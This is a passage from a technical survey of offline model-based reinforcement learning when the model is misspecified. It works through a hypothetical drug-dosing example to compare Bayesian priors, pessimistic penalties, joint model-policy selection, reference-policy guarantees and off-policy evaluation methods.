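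Fellows and colleagues' bound on regret has no term for the prior, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. The proof requires the data to determine the parameters near the best setting. They suggest that a prior can help meet this condition when the data alone do not. But for c, all the precision would then come from the prior, and more charts would not add to it, so the prior's influence does not fade where coverage is missing.

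Their experiments relied on broad data instead. They note that without an informative prior, the log must include poor, medium and expert behaviour. On part of the half-cheetah data, their policy achieved nearly 1.5 times the return of the best policy that contributed to the log.

### A narrow posterior around a wrong model

When the model class excludes the truth, more data can make the posterior more certain of a wrong answer. Suppose the ward uses a flat prior and fits a straight line to 300 records, 100 each at 0, 1 and 2 units. If the recorded averages match the true ones, the posterior for the slope has a mean of 2.00 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The predicted average benefit of 4 units is 8.33, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The true benefit is 0, which is 38 standard deviations from the prediction and would be 380 away with 30,000 records.

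Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions When the Model Is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the parameter settings whose predictions are closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is weighted by how often each situation appears in the data. In Fellows and colleagues' analysis, the posterior probability of parameter settings far from the best ones shrinks exponentially with the number of records.

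The 300 records favour the sloping line over a flat line at the average benefit by about 10¹⁷⁴ to 1, so no realistic prior over straight lines could outweigh them.

A policy that adapts would not help the first patients either, because 4 units is the best choice under every line with appreciable posterior probability. The slope would turn negative only after about 71 failures, just as it took many failures when the ward refitted the line after each patient. If a recurrent network were trained on patients simulated from these lines, its training data would contain no such run of failures, so its developers could not predict how it would respond to one.

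The posterior can also fail to settle on the best model in the class. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) give examples in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*. Their regression model assumed the same amount of noise in every record, but some records had none. As the sample grew, the posterior favoured increasingly complex and inaccurate models, although the class contained a good one.

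Their repair raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so each record counts for less. They choose η by testing how well the posterior predicts each record from the ones before it. On the ward, an η of 0.1 would make 300 records count as 30. The standard deviation for 4 units would rise from 0.22 to 0.70, but the prediction would still be 8.33. η would have to be about 1/360 to bring the true value within two standard deviations, and the whole log would then count for less than one record. The repair can help when the class contains a good model that the posterior has missed, but this class contains only straight lines, and none of them describes the drug well.

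A prior that covers more than one class is more useful here. Suppose the developer gives the curve with a squared term only a one-in-a-million chance against the straight line, and puts a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the extra coefficient. After the same 300 records, the odds are about 20 million to 1 in favour of the curve, and the program recommends 2 units. The developer only has to allow for the possibility that the response is curved. However, the cubic term is zero at all three logged doses, so the records cannot distinguish the quadratic from the cubic. The odds between those two remain the prior odds.

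### Guarantees that average over the prior

In *Bayesian Decision-Making Under Misspecified Priors with Applications to Meta-Learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) studied how much reward an online learner loses when its prior is wrong. They analysed Thompson sampling, which draws a model from the posterior before each decision and takes the action that is best in that model. If the prior differs from the correct one by ε in total variation, the expected total reward over H decisions changes by at most about H²ε, and in the worst case the change can be that large, up to a constant factor.

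With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 1%, H²ε is 1 for ten decisions, out of a maximum total reward of 10. For 100 decisions, it is 100, which equals the maximum total reward, so the bound rules out nothing. Unlike Thompson sampling, an offline policy with fixed behaviour cannot use new results to correct the prior.

These figures are averages over many problems drawn from the correct prior, and the loss in a single problem can be much larger. Suppose c varies between wards, with mean 0.16 and standard deviation 0.1, but the developer uses a mean of 0.17. The two priors differ by 4% in total variation, but the recommendation changes from 2 units to 4. This lowers the benefit by 0.16 on average across all wards, but by 4 in the ward of the example, where c is 0.

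*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) uses priors to share information between actions. The thesis covers single decisions with many options, such as which item to recommend from a large catalogue. Its structured prior assumes that the rewards of different actions depend on a few hidden factors, so records of one action also inform predictions about others. Aouali proves that the average shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, even if the log does not cover every action. In experiments, the method's advantage over standard reward models grew with the number of actions.

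The same idea could help the ward with a drug it has never used. Suppose the effects of three related drugs vary around an unknown shared average with a standard deviation of 1, and the charts show effects of 5 and 7 for the first two. With a flat prior on the shared average, the predicted effect of the third is 6, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A model that treated the drugs separately could not predict the third drug's effect.

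Aouali's guarantee also holds only on average over problems drawn from the assumed prior. If the third drug works by a different mechanism from the first two, the prediction may be far off, and more charts on the first two would not correct it.

### Bayesian policies on benchmarks

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tests whether a policy can do well by maximising its average return over an ensemble, without a penalty for uncertainty. It begins with a choice between two slot machines. The log contains only the first machine, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's members disagree roughly ten times as much about the second machine as about the first.

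A policy with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always plays the first slot machine. The Bayesian policy briefly tries the second, then stays with whichever seems better. Over 100 plays, it does slightly worse than the cautious policy when the second machine is worse, and much better when the second machine is better. Such trials are riskier in medicine, where a failed dose can injure a patient.

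The paper's full method, NEUBAY, uses an ensemble of 100 dynamics models and a recurrent policy. Each simulation starts from a point in the log, with the history up to that point, and uses one model throughout. It stops when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log. These simulations often last 64 to 512 steps, instead of the usual few.

The long simulations reduce the overestimation that Sims and colleagues traced to the final states of short simulations. With γ = 0.99, the estimated value of the final state has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. When NEUBAY stopped simulations at a lower level of disagreement, one that 10% of the logged situations exceeded, its average score on the D4RL walking robots fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

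The table compares NEUBAY with the best competing method on each group of data sets. For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison covers only methods that learn a dynamics model.

| Tasks | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking robots, with narrower data | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
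| AntMaze, finding a way through a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 data sets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality data sets and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. The paper suggests that a poor approximation to the posterior may explain the weak results on narrow data. That would be a serious limitation for the ward, because the choice of prior matters most when coverage is narrow.

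Changes to the ensemble support this explanation. On the D4RL robots, the average score fell to 71.6 when the number of models was reduced from 100 to 20, and to 65.9 when it was reduced to 5. Removing the policy's memory lowered the score only to 75.8, and on the NeoRL robots it raised the score slightly. Adapting during use therefore contributed little to the results for walking robots. In the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero, however, removing memory lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

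NEUBAY's results also varied between training runs. On one walker data set, it averaged 106.4 with a standard deviation of 23.0 over six runs, while most of the leading methods had standard deviations below 3. On a hopper data set, it scored 54.2, but adding a penalty for uncertain predictions raised this to 105.8. The paper recommends restoring such penalties where safety is critical. Like the methods it was compared with, NEUBAY was tuned in the real task for each data set, with two settings adjusted.

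Ni and colleagues, three of whom also worked on NEUBAY, use "prior" to mean a starting policy rather than a set of beliefs about models. They recommend an "adaptive policy prior", which can still improve after deployment. It may improve by remembering what has happened while its parameters stay fixed, by planning ahead during use, or through further training. Ni and colleagues argue that offline training should preserve this ability, because a good action is hard to recover once its probability has fallen almost to zero. They regard Bayesian learning as one way to train such a policy.

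They also argue that a policy can adapt safely, avoiding risks while still revising its decisions as evidence arrives. That depends partly on how soon the evidence arrives. Blood pressure responds within the hour, so a policy could adjust the same patient's next dose. The stroke study measured disability after three months, and by then a hospital would have treated many more patients under the same policy.

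### Where a good prior could come from

A general fact about the drug may be enough to settle the dose. Suppose a pharmacologist knows that between 0 and 4 units, each extra amount of drug adds no more benefit than the amount before it, so the slope of the benefit curve never increases. For the cubic, c is then at most 1/9, and the benefit is at most 3.67 for 3 units and 2.67 for 4. The program recommends 2 units, although nobody has recorded a higher dose. But the assumption may be false if the drug works only above some threshold. A developer who is unsure should give larger values of c a small probability instead of excluding them, so that later records can still correct the prior.

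Another hospital's charts may include the higher doses. Suppose those charts give an estimate of 0.02 for c, and experts expect c to differ between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the ward uses these figures as its prior, the chance that c exceeds 1/6 is about 0.2%. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the chance is 23%. The ward's own charts contain no information about c, so the ward cannot use them to tell which standard deviation is right. The other hospital's charts may be missing the same variables. If doctors in both places gave high doses mainly to the sickest patients, the prior would contain the same error.

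For some conditions, researchers have used knowledge of the body to build detailed simulators, such as the diabetes simulator that Frost and colleagues used. A developer can vary a simulator's settings within plausible limits and treat each version as a draw from the prior. This produces predictions for doses that doctors never gave, but any process missing from the simulator will be missing from every version.

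Pretrained networks can supply knowledge that nobody has written down as equations, such as what Dreamer 4 learned from Minecraft video. Aouali uses diffusion models as priors for online learning with many actions. But a large network has no single parameter like c that a pharmacologist could inspect, so the ward would have to check its predictions at specific doses against outside evidence. If the network was trained on the ward's own charts, using it as a prior and then updating on those charts would count the same patients twice and make the posterior too narrow.

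## Choosing cautious policies when the model is known to be wrong

A developer who has neither a correct model class nor a reliable prior can still limit how much a policy relies on a wrong model. Most methods do this through pessimism, which takes two main forms. Some penalise actions when the model's predictions are uncertain. Others keep the policy near the logged data, or lower the estimated value of anything outside it, however certain the predictions are.

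### Penalties, halts and lowered values

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, change the reward that the program earns in simulation:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a).

Here u(s, a) estimates the dynamics model's error after action a in state s, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The program then searches for the policy with the highest penalised return inside the model. The justification for rewards between 0 and 1 has three steps.

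1. The error in a policy's predicted return comes from the gap, in each simulated hour, between the expected value of the next state under the model and under the real dynamics. Adding up these gaps with discounting and multiplying by γ gives the total error.
2. No return exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so each gap is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the total variation between the two distributions of the next state.
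3. If u is never smaller than that total variation, setting λ to γ/(1 − γ) deducts at least the whole error. The penalised return then never exceeds the true return.

With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so a total variation of 1% cancels almost an entire hour's reward. The argument holds even if the model class does not contain the truth, provided that u never understates the error. For the proof, Yu and colleagues assume that an oracle supplies such a u. In practice, they use the largest standard deviation that any model in an ensemble predicts. *MOPO*'s successors have tried other estimates, and *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that all of these ensemble heuristics stand in for a true upper bound. A common choice is disagreement between the models, which, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, measures what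 a model does not know because its data are limited. Disagreement therefore reflects estimation error, and it can be low even when every model is wrong, because the models may share the same wrong formula.

MOReL, the method of Kidambi and colleagues, uses a hard limit instead of a gradual penalty. It treats a state-action pair as known only if the developer can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is below a chosen level. If a simulated patient's state and dose form an unknown pair, the simulation moves to an artificial state called HALT, which the patient can never leave and which earns the lowest reward every hour. A policy's return in this altered model can exceed its true return only by an amount that depends on the model's error in the known region. The practical version trains four networks and treats a pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more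 than a threshold.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues, in *COMBO*, found that uncertainty estimates from neural networks could be inaccurate, so their method does without them. It learns a value function Q by repeatedly minimising

β × (average Q in simulation − average Q in the log) + ½ × (average squared error in the Bellman equation).

The first term in COMBO's training objective lowers the estimated values of states and actions that the policy reaches in simulation and raises the values of those in the log. Under certain conditions, the resulting estimates are provably lower bounds on the true values. COMBO had the highest score on 9 of 12 standard data sets for simulated robots.

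### The rules applied to a single dose

In the single-dose example, the straight line fitted to doses of 0, 1 and 2 units predicts a benefit of 8.33 for a dose of 4 units, but the true benefit is 0. Suppose the ward has 300 records, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The table shows the predictions after three different deductions.

| Dose | Predicted benefit | Standard deviation of the prediction | Minus 2 standard deviations | Minus 40 standard deviations | Minus the actual error |
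|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.15 | −3.32 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.06 | 2.22 | 0.02 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 0.09 | 4.15 | 0.68 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 6.33 | 0.15 | 6.03 | 0.22 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 0.22 | 7.89 | −0.46 | 0.00 |

After a deduction of two standard deviations, 4 units still scores far higher than the other doses. The program recommends 2 units only if it deducts between about 33 and 59 standard deviations, and a developer who did not know the true curve would have no reason to choose a number in that range. With 30,000 records, the standard deviations are ten times smaller, so the required multiple is ten times larger. The last column shows that *MOPO*'s argument is sound, because the program recommends the best dose when the penalty is the actual error. But nobody can compute that error from the log.

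The working version of *MOPO* does no better here. If the model assumes the same noise at every dose, it predicts the same standard deviation at every dose, so the penalty does not affect the ranking. MOReL's four models differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Straight lines trained this way converge to the same line, so 4 units would count as known. If each line were a draw from the posterior, the lines would disagree 2.4 times as much at 4 units as at 2. A threshold set at the highest disagreement within the log would then exclude 3 and 4 units. Disagreement would then measure distance from the data, though it would badly understate the error.

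COMBO's penalty also fails if the value function is a straight line. Suppose the program fits the line to the log alone and the current policy always gives 4 units. The penalty reduces the slope from 2 to 2 − 4.5β. If β is below 4/9, the program keeps recommending 4 units. If β is larger, the slope turns negative and the program switches to 0 units. The penalty then lowers the value of 0 units, which raises the slope to 2 + 1.5β, and the program returns to 4 units.

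Banning unlogged doses works here because the line ranks 0, 1 and 2 units correctly, so the program recommends 2. But if 1% of the patients had received 4 units, the ban would no longer exclude that dose, and the line would still rank it highest. The ward could instead limit the density ratio, which is 100 for a policy that always gives 4 units and about 3 for one that always gives 2. If each of the doses 0, 1, 2 and 4 made up a quarter of the log, no such limit would separate them, and the line would slope downwards, so the program would recommend 0 units. Coverage limits protect only against errors outside the well-covered part of the log.

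When the state is a full patient chart, almost no combination of state and dose occurs twice, so the ward would need another model, which can also be wrong, to judge which combinations the data cover. Wang and colleagues use a diffusion model for this in DOSER, their method that gives some unusual actions a bonus. They add random noise to an action and have the model restore the original. A large restoration error indicates that the action is unusual in that state, and they set the cut-off from the errors on the logged actions.

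### The price of staying near the log

If the doctors had given only 0 or 1 unit, a policy barred from unlogged doses would choose 1 unit, with a benefit of 3 instead of 4. If they had given only 0 or 4 units, neither permitted dose would have any benefit, and the regret would be 4. The policy could instead test an uncertain dose on a patient, as Bayesian methods may do, but that patient would bear the risk.

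Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline method can avoid this cost in every problem. Suppose the best policy spends a small share ε of its discounted time on states and actions missing from the log. For γ of at least 0.95 and small enough ε, there are problems in which every policy learned from the log has

regret ≥ R_max × ε / (4 × (1 − γ)² × log(1/(1 − γ))),

where rewards range from −R_max to R_max. With γ = 0.99, the largest ε the result covers is about 0.2%, and the regret is then at least 1.2 × R_max. This is only 0.6% of the maximum regret, but it remains however many records the log contains.

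Their experiments show a much larger practical effect. They collected logs of equal size from a partly trained policy and from one that acted at random, then ran MOReL on each.

| Robot | Return of the partly trained policy, approximately | MOReL, log from that policy | MOReL, log of random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 | 3,642 | 2,354 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,000 | 6,028 | 2,698 |
| Walker | 1,000 | 3,709 | 1,290 |
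| Ant (four legs) | 1,000 | 3,663 | 1,001 |

MOReL's policies performed far better than the partly trained policy, so pessimism still allowed considerable improvement. On all four robots, MOReL learned much worse policies from the random logs than from the partly trained policy's logs.

A cautious method can also miss good behaviour that the log does contain. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that *MOPO* often cannot recover expert performance even when the data include it. On a hopper log that mixes expert and mediocre behaviour, *MOPO* scored 23.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while plain imitation scored 111.9. On the same kind of log for the walker, however, *MOPO* scored 44.6 and imitation only 6.4. The poor hopper result could come from excessive caution or from the edge-of-reach fault described earlier. *Uncertainty-Aware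 Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) nevertheless adapts *MOPO*'s penalty for use on real robots.

Wang and colleagues object that uniform penalties also suppress good actions that are missing from the logs. The bonus they propose relies on the dynamics model's predictions, so it could be dangerous if that model is misspecified. If the model wrongly predicted a normal blood pressure after a very high dose, the program would reward that dose instead of penalising it. Pessimism can also help for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, it kept robots upright even when the rewards were wrong, but this depended on how the logs were recorded.

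### A separate model for each policy

The methods so far fit one model, or one ensemble, and then look for a policy. Dong and colleagues instead choose the model and the policy together, so a model needs to be accurate only in the situations its paired policy leads to. Their algorithm takes a finite list of policies and a finite list of dynamics models, and scores every pair.

1. Simulate the policy in the model, and record the predicted return and how often each state and action occurs.
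2. Divide those frequencies by the frequencies in the log to get density ratios. Where a ratio exceeds a cut-off ζ, replace it with zero.
3. Weight the logged records by these ratios, and compare the model's predicted next states with the recorded ones. The comparison uses a set of test functions, which stand in for the unknown value function. Keep the largest average discrepancy that any test function produces.
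4. Deduct that discrepancy from the predicted return, along with a penalty for the share of simulated time in which the ratio exceeded ζ.

The resulting score is

lower bound = predicted return − (1/(1 − γ)) × (largest discrepancy + V_max × share of time above the cut-off),

where V_max is the largest possible return. The algorithm returns the policy from the highest-scoring pair. The true return is at least this score, minus allowances for limited data, errors in the estimated log frequencies and a set of test functions that misses the true value function. (The printed lemma has the wrong sign on two of these allowances, but the proof has the right one.)

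In the earlier ten-room example, a planner with a single fitted model earned on average a tenth of the best return. This algorithm can pair the policy "enter room 3, take action 3" with the model in which action 3 always works. The model is wrong about the other rooms, but the policy never enters them, so those errors don't lower the score. With enough data, the algorithm finds an optimal policy.

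The idea also works for the single dose if we apply it to predicted benefits. The score for always giving 2 units is the predicted benefit at 2 units minus the distance between that prediction and the recorded average. A straight line through the true value at 2 units gives a score of 4. No line can score above 3 for 1 unit or above 0 for 0 units. An unlogged dose cannot score above 0 because its deduction equals the largest possible benefit. If the log includes 4 units, that dose cannot score above 0 either, because its average recorded benefit is 0. The program therefore recommends 2 units whenever that dose is well represented in the log, even if a quarter of the patients received 4 units. For a single decision, though, this only compares recorded averages, as reweighting the log did earlier. The approach is more useful when decisions follow one another and a model can combine records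 from different patients into one course of treatment.

#### The safe-improvement guarantee

Theorem 4 compares the chosen policy with any other policy π on the list. It guarantees that the chosen policy's true return is at least

return of π − 6 × V_max × ε_ρ(π)/(1 − γ)² − V_max × ε_μ(π)/(1 − γ),

minus allowances like those for the lower bound. Here ε_ρ(π) is the average total variation error of the best model for π, measured only where π goes. The other term, ε_μ(π), is the share of π's time spent where the density ratio exceeds half the cut-off.

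If π is the doctors' own policy, every density ratio is 1, so ε_μ is zero for any cut-off above 2. The new policy should therefore do about as well as the doctors or better, provided that some model in the class describes the doctors' own patients accurately. This condition is much weaker than realizability. But the constants are large: the first deduction exceeds V_max once ε_ρ passes 0.17% with γ = 0.9, or 0.0017% with γ = 0.99. For long treatments, the theorem supports the approach in principle but would rarely give the ward a useful numerical guarantee.

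#### A linear-quadratic test and the robot benchmarks

Dong and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, and the penalty is quadratic. The state is a single number between −1 and 1, which the controller should bring to zero. Each of five models matches the true dynamics on one interval of length 1 and predicts that the state never moves outside it. The seven candidate policies push the state towards different targets. The logged data cover most states and actions, so errors come mainly from the models.

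The algorithm chose the optimal policy, which pushes the state towards zero. Minimax model learning (MML), an earlier method that looks for one model with a small error under every plausible weighting of the log, chose a worse policy. For the optimal policy, the model that is accurate from −0.25 to 0.75 had a much smaller discrepancy than the one accurate from 0 to 1, as expected, since a state held near zero will often fall slightly below it, where the second model is not accurate. Smaller values of the cut-off ζ made the lower bound too pessimistic.

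They then used *MOPO* to train policies for two simulated robots, training each policy inside one of five dynamics models. Each method then selected a policy using the log. The table gives average true returns over five random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. For MML, it shows the best of three versions.

| Robot and log | *MOPO* | MML | Joint selection, linear test functions | Joint selection, quadratic test functions |
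|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 175 (95) | 379 (466) | 592 (523) | 809 (503) |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 184 (94) | 161 (132) | 261 (158) | 243 (134) |
| Hopper, expert | 80 (63) | 94 (88) | 118 (62) | 121 (73) |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 600 (668) | 3,858 (1,231) | 3,290 (1,753) | 2,484 (1,527) |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | −487 (48) | −77 (253) | 207 (510) | 193 (432) |

Joint selection had the best average on four of the five logs, but the spreads are large and mostly overlap. All the hopper policies were poor, whereas MOReL reached about 3,600 on that robot, although from different logs. A selection method cannot choose a policy better than its best candidate, and Dong and colleagues could not train a policy directly on their lower bound because their version of it is not differentiable.

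### Fitting the model to the decision

A limited model class cannot describe everything accurately, but it may describe what matters for choosing actions. Decision-aware fitting chooses parameters for the quality of the resulting decisions instead of the accuracy of the predictions. *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues, 2021) developed a version for an agent that learns online. The program computes action values that satisfy the Bellman equation inside the model, then measures how far those values are from satisfying it on real transitions. It uses implicit differentiation to calculate how a small change in the model's parameters would affect this error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

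One direct test of misspecification shrank the hidden layers of the model's networks in CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Even with one unit per hidden layer, the decision-aware model remained useful, and in one run the agent achieved the maximum return of 500. An ordinary model of the same size predicted the next state more accurately but led to much lower returns. The ordinary model used its limited capacity to follow changes in the cart's velocity. The decision-aware model predicted an almost constant velocity and unrealistic positions, and its prediction error was higher than that of a network with random weights.

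A class that small was enough for CartPole because the task requires only a choice between pushing left and pushing right. In the single-dose example, every sloping line recommends either 0 or 4 units, and both doses are worthless, so fitting the line differently cannot help. Decision-aware fitting works only if at least one model in the class leads to a good decision. It also needs evidence about the decisions themselves. Nikishin and colleagues' agent could get that evidence by trying its current policy and adding the results to its data, but an offline program can measure the Bellman error only for logged actions.

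Offline model-based methods add pessimism to guard against model errors. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines RAMBO, a 2022 method that trains the dynamics model both to fit the logged data and to lower the current policy's estimated value. A coefficient, 0.0003 by default, sets the weight of the second aim. On one half-cheetah log, raising it from zero to 0.005 made no clear difference to the estimated values. At 0.05, the estimates fell without limit, and at 0.1 training collapsed. A developer would struggle to set a moderate level of caution by adjusting this coefficient.

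ROMI trains the model to predict a next state whose value is close to the lowest value of any state within a distance ξ of the recorded next state. If a patient's next pressure was 68 mmHg and ξ is 5, the worst pressure within that distance is 63, just below the safe range, so the model learns to predict an outcome about as bad as 63. Increasing ξ makes the program more cautious.

Qiao and colleagues also found a weakness in fitting values alone. A predicted state can have the right value but be far from the real state, so the next prediction starts from the wrong place. ROMI therefore fits the model by maximum likelihood, but learns a weight for each record so that the fitted model also meets the value target. It did significantly better than RAMBO and matched or exceeded other leading methods, especially on data sets where RAMBO did poorly. Its guarantee is still incomplete, because how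 much it can overestimate a value depends on the model's largest error anywhere in the simulations, including outside the log, and nobody can measure that error offline.

### Doing no worse than a reference policy

A hospital may care less about finding the best policy than about not making its present care worse. ARMOR, which Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed, aims for this directly. It first keeps every model in the class that fits the log almost as well as the best one, with a tolerance α. It then chooses the policy that maximises

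the smallest value, over all the models kept, of (return of the policy − return of the reference policy).

The proof relies on the program being able to choose the reference policy itself, which scores exactly zero in every model. The policy it chooses must therefore score at least zero in the worst model. If the true dynamics and rewards are among the models kept, the chosen policy is also at least as good as the reference in reality. This holds even if the log contains no data on the reference policy's actions.

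The guarantee holds only if the model class contains the true model. Suppose the ward uses the cubic model of benefit, which meets this condition, and the logged data are consistent with any coefficient c between −0.5 and 0.5. With the doctors' mix of doses as the reference, 2 units are better than the reference by 1.67 in every model, while 4 units could be far worse, so ARMOR recommends 2. If the reference is to give everyone 4 units, ARMOR keeps that dose, because some of the models predict that any change would be harmful. The resulting policy is no worse than the reference, as guaranteed, but it is worthless. Bhardwaj and colleagues stress that choosing a reference means choosing the goal of learning.

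The guarantee fails with the class of straight lines. For a large log and the usual tolerance, ARMOR keeps only lines that slope steeply upwards. It would replace the doctors' mix with 4 units and predict that the benefit would rise by about 6, when it would fall by 2.33.

Bhardwaj and colleagues outline how to extend the result to a misspecified model class. The developer has to increase α to allow for the misspecification error, and the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on that error. They suspect that a small total variation error may not be enough, because a model with a small error can still give a rare event far too low a probability, which can greatly reduce the model's likelihood. They suggest requiring the model's log-probabilities to be close to the true ones for every possible outcome.

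The ward would also need to know how much to increase α. To stop ARMOR from recommending 4 units, α has to be large enough to keep a flat line among the models ARMOR considers. With 300 records, the flat line's log-likelihood is about 400 below that of the best line, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of records. The usual α would be about 17, assuming a class of a million models, a 5% chance of failure and a constant of 1. Once the flat line is included, ARMOR also has no basis for moving from the doctors' mix to 2 units, so the larger α prevents the real improvement as well as the false one.

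Bhardwaj and colleagues tested ARMOR on 14 data sets from simulated tasks, using reference policies that imitated experts and took actions outside the data. The learned policies were no worse than the references on all 14, judging by overlapping confidence intervals, and clearly better on five. Without the reference policy, ARMOR did worse than that policy on 12 of the 14. These experiments used neural networks, which may have come close enough to the true dynamics for the guarantee to hold approximately. The guarantee can also fail if training does not find a model that is nearly the worst one for the policy.

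## Detecting misspecification before deployment

The guarantees of these cautious methods depend on how wrong the model is, so the ward needs to estimate that before it uses a policy, using only its old charts. Some modelling errors show up clearly in the charts, but others can't be detected from them at all.

### Prediction error on held-out charts

The most common check is to set some charts aside, fit the model to the rest, and measure how well it predicts the ones set aside. For example, if individual benefits vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1, the straight line fitted to doses of 0, 1 and 2 units has an average squared error of about 1.22 on new charts from the same doctors. Even a perfect model would have an error of 1.00, because no model can predict the chance variation between patients. A developer who does not know how large that variation is cannot tell how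 close 1.22 is to the best possible error.

The developer can detect the misspecification here because many patients received the same dose. With 100 patients per dose, the recorded average at 1 unit is 3 ± 0.1, but the line predicts 2.33. Statisticians call this comparison a lack-of-fit test, and the line clearly fails it. When the state is a patient's whole chart, hardly any two patients are alike, so the developer has to fit a more flexible model and see whether the held-out error falls. In the dose example, a quadratic would lower it to about 1.00.

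Held-out error can also favour the worse of two models. Developers often score a simulator by the average distance between its simulated next state and the recorded one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that this score is biased when outcomes are random. Suppose a patient's next blood pressure averages 75 mmHg with a standard deviation of 10. A correct simulator draws a random pressure from this distribution, which differs from the recorded one by 11.3 mmHg on average. A simulator that always outputs 75 is off by only 8.0 on average, so it scores better. But it predicts that every such patient will be in the safe range of 65 to 85, when about a third will not. Scoring by likelihood avoids this bias, but most complex simulators do not output probabilities.

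### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's return from previously collected data. The two standard methods are fitted Q-evaluation, which learns values through a series of regressions, and importance weighting, which reweights the recorded results.

For a single dose, fitted Q-evaluation is one regression of benefit on dose. If the regression fits a straight line, it estimates the benefit of 4 units at 8.33, repeating the error it is meant to detect. A different model class would give a more independent check, but developers must choose that class and its settings. Liu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because developers use the evaluator to tune the training but have nothing to tune the evaluator with.

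Importance weighting does not depend on the fitted line. If 100 of 10,000 patients received 4 units, it averages their results and gets about 0, which exposes the error. If nobody received 4 units, it gives no estimate, which at least alerts the developer. For long treatments, though, too few recorded stays match the new policy to give a reliable estimate.

Neither method detects a missing variable. In the two-drug example, importance weighting and a perfectly flexible fitted Q-evaluation would both predict 85% survival if everyone received the standard drug, but the true figure is 65%.

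### Choosing between value functions

The log does not contain the true values, so a developer cannot directly check which of several candidate value functions is most accurate. The usual substitute is to check how well each candidate satisfies the Bellman equation on held-out records. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) faces the same difficulty when choosing a setting of its own evaluator, and treats that choice as a separate model-selection problem.

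The simplest score squares the gap between the two sides of the equation in each record. This penalises correct values when outcomes are random. Suppose a third of the ward's records come from new patients, a third from stable patients and a third from deteriorated patients. New patients receive no reward in their first hour and are equally likely to stabilise or deteriorate. Stable patients receive a reward of 1 every hour from then on, and deteriorated patients receive nothing. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 4.5 for new patients, 10 for stable patients and 0 for deteriorated patients. A second candidate assigns the same value to stable and deteriorated patients.

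| Candidate | New | Stable | Deteriorated | Average squared gap | LSTD-Tournament score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 6.75 | 0 |
| Second candidate | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.17 | 1.67 |

The squared gap favours the second candidate, because the true values cannot predict which new patients will stabilise. Liu and colleagues proposed LSTD-Tournament, which does not square the gap. It multiplies the gap in each record by the value one candidate gives that record, averages the products, and repeats this with every candidate as the multiplier. The score is the largest of these averages, ignoring sign. Chance variation cancels out in the averages, so the true values score best.

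Liu and colleagues assume in their proofs that the true value function is among the candidates. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) drop this assumption in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*. Their method uses the differences between candidates as multipliers and subtracts a penalty from each average. They bound the chosen candidate's error relative to that of the best candidate, even if every candidate is wrong. The simplest version needs a technical condition on the log and the policy, and another version replaces that condition with estimates of the density ratio. In tests, the simplest version performed about as well as LSTD-Tournament, and often better on the hopper robot.

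These methods rank candidates but do not show that the top-ranked one is accurate. Liu and colleagues tested selectors on hopper simulators with different amounts of random noise. As the candidates' noise levels moved further from the true one, the error grew similarly for all the methods. Most also did worse when the log covered the new policy poorly. *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026), on predicting dropout from online courses, argues that researchers should first measure whether a perfect selector could beat the best single model, and whether distribution shift is large enough to dominate the result.

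A wrong candidate can even pass a Bellman test perfectly, as θ = 5 would in the earlier example where value = θ × score. No Bellman test on those records can distinguish it from the true values.

### Posterior information loss

Fellows and colleagues propose a check on the dynamics model itself. It uses the posterior information loss, the measure of model error in their regret bound. For Gaussian models with the correct noise variance σ², the loss has two parts:

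loss = squared-error term + variance term,

squared-error term = average of (mean prediction − true mean)² / 2σ²,

variance term = average of (one model's prediction − mean prediction)² / 2σ².

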